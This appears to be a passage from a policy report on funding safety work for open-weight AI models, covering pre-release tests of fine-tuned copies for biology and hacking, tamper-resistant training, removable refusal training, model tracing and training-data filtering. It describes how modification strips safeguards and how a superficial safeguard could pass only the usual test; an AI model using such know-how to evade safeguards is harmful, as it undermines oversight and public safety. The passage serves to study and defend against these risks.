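An ordinary safety test shows how a model behaves as published. If attackers are likely to modify the model, the developer should test a modified version before release. Testers choose a dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons, train a copy of the model to be as good at it as they can, and compare the copy with models people can already download. If the copy is much more capable, the developer can still withhold the weights.

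Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for biology and hacking and found that the modified versions still performed worse than o3, a closed model it already sold. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

A weak attack can make a dangerous model look safe. Results vary with the testers' data and settings, and a safeguard that defeats one attack may fail against another. Researchers haven't agreed whether to measure resistance in training steps, computing power or human effort. A developer could exploit this by building a superficial safeguard that works only against the usual test. Independent testers who choose their own attacks would make this harder, but they need funding.

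### Gaps that funding could close

Casper and colleagues looked at what developers say about safeguards in the documentation of ten popular language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. The table shows their count alongside safety work that funding could support.

| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it | What money could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Safer training data | 6 | Experiments with larger models and more languages |
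| Tamper-resistant training | 0 | Independent attacks on proposed methods |
| Tests of modified models | 1 | Shared tools and agreed measures |
| Gradual release of the model | 0 | Studies of whether people can steal the parts held back |
| Tracing copies and derivatives | 0 | Marks that survive modification, and faster comparison of models |

A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, so the table is a better guide to what outsiders can learn than to what companies do. Some of the six developers that mentioned data were also describing later fine-tuning, which is easier to undo.

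This research is a public good, like other safety work on open software, and companies have even less reason to pay for it because no safeguard will hold against everyone. If the imaginary university group spends €2 million on training, for example, a filter as cheap as the one in *Deep Ignorance* would add less than €20,000. But if the filter doesn't work, the group may have to repeat the whole training run. A funder could pay for that experiment once and publish the method, including what went wrong, for every later project to use.

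Better tracing would help hosting platforms find renamed copies of models they have removed. Current methods compare models in pairs, which would mean millions of comparisons on a site like Hugging Face, and most hidden identifying marks disappear when someone compresses or fine-tunes a model. Some safety work needs developers' permission more than it needs funding, because several major open developers restrict safety testing in their terms or do not promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith.

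### The safety research that open weights allow

Supporters of openness object that restrictions and safeguards are only part of safety. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model's internal activity, retrain it and keep the same version for years. A company that sells access to a closed model can replace it overnight, and earlier experiments then can't be repeated. Casper and colleagues, who mostly write about the risks, agree that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

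Open weights also let small groups check a developer's work. Agarwal (2026), of Anzen Research, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with its filter active, and then the published weights on another company's servers without a filter. The results varied so much with the setup that Agarwal warned against basing policy on any single score. The second setup also had the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the audit can't isolate the effect of the filter. But anyone can repeat the test on the same weights with only one setting changed.

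Results from open research can make closed models safer too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on data that excludes dangerous biology, then connect it to a specialist database only for users it trusts. They published their models and code so that others could study the effects of removing part of the training data.

This argument supports some releases better than others. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far too weak to add much danger, and the researchers needed control of the training data more than frontier performance. Outsiders can't tell from K3.1 Pro's weights what Moonshot removed, so the university's fully open model would be more useful for studying filtering, even if it were much less capable. Some behaviour may appear only in the strongest models, but developers could let selected researchers examine those without publishing the weights. The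 weakness is that the company would decide who gets access.

### Spending that lasts

Refusal training is still worth funding, since most people use a model without modifying it. But it benefits only the model that receives it, and the benefit ends for anyone who removes the training. Safety work on a base model, which others adapt, affects more models because the derivatives inherit any gaps in its knowledge. A funder that helps keep dangerous biology out of a popular base model also affects thousands of hobbyists it has no contact with. They will use the filtered model only if it is about as good as the alternatives, so the funder has to fund the model's quality as well as its safety. Older unfiltered models will stay in circulation, but fewer people will want them as they become outdated.

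An evaluation's score soon goes out of date, but testers can reuse its tools and simulated networks on the next model.

Defences outside the model hold up best because they do not depend on which model an attacker uses. Once a web server's owner patches a flaw, K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's model and human attackers can no longer exploit it. Companies that make DNA to order can likewise screen for dangerous sequences, whoever designed them. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so this work must be funded and staffed before a new ability appears.

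Victims of sexual deepfakes have no comparable defence, since they can't install a patch. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Early work on the base model matters more here, especially keeping abuse images out of its training data. Among the image and video generators that Casper and colleagues reviewed, only FLUX and Alibaba's Wan had documentation that mentioned choosing training data for safety.
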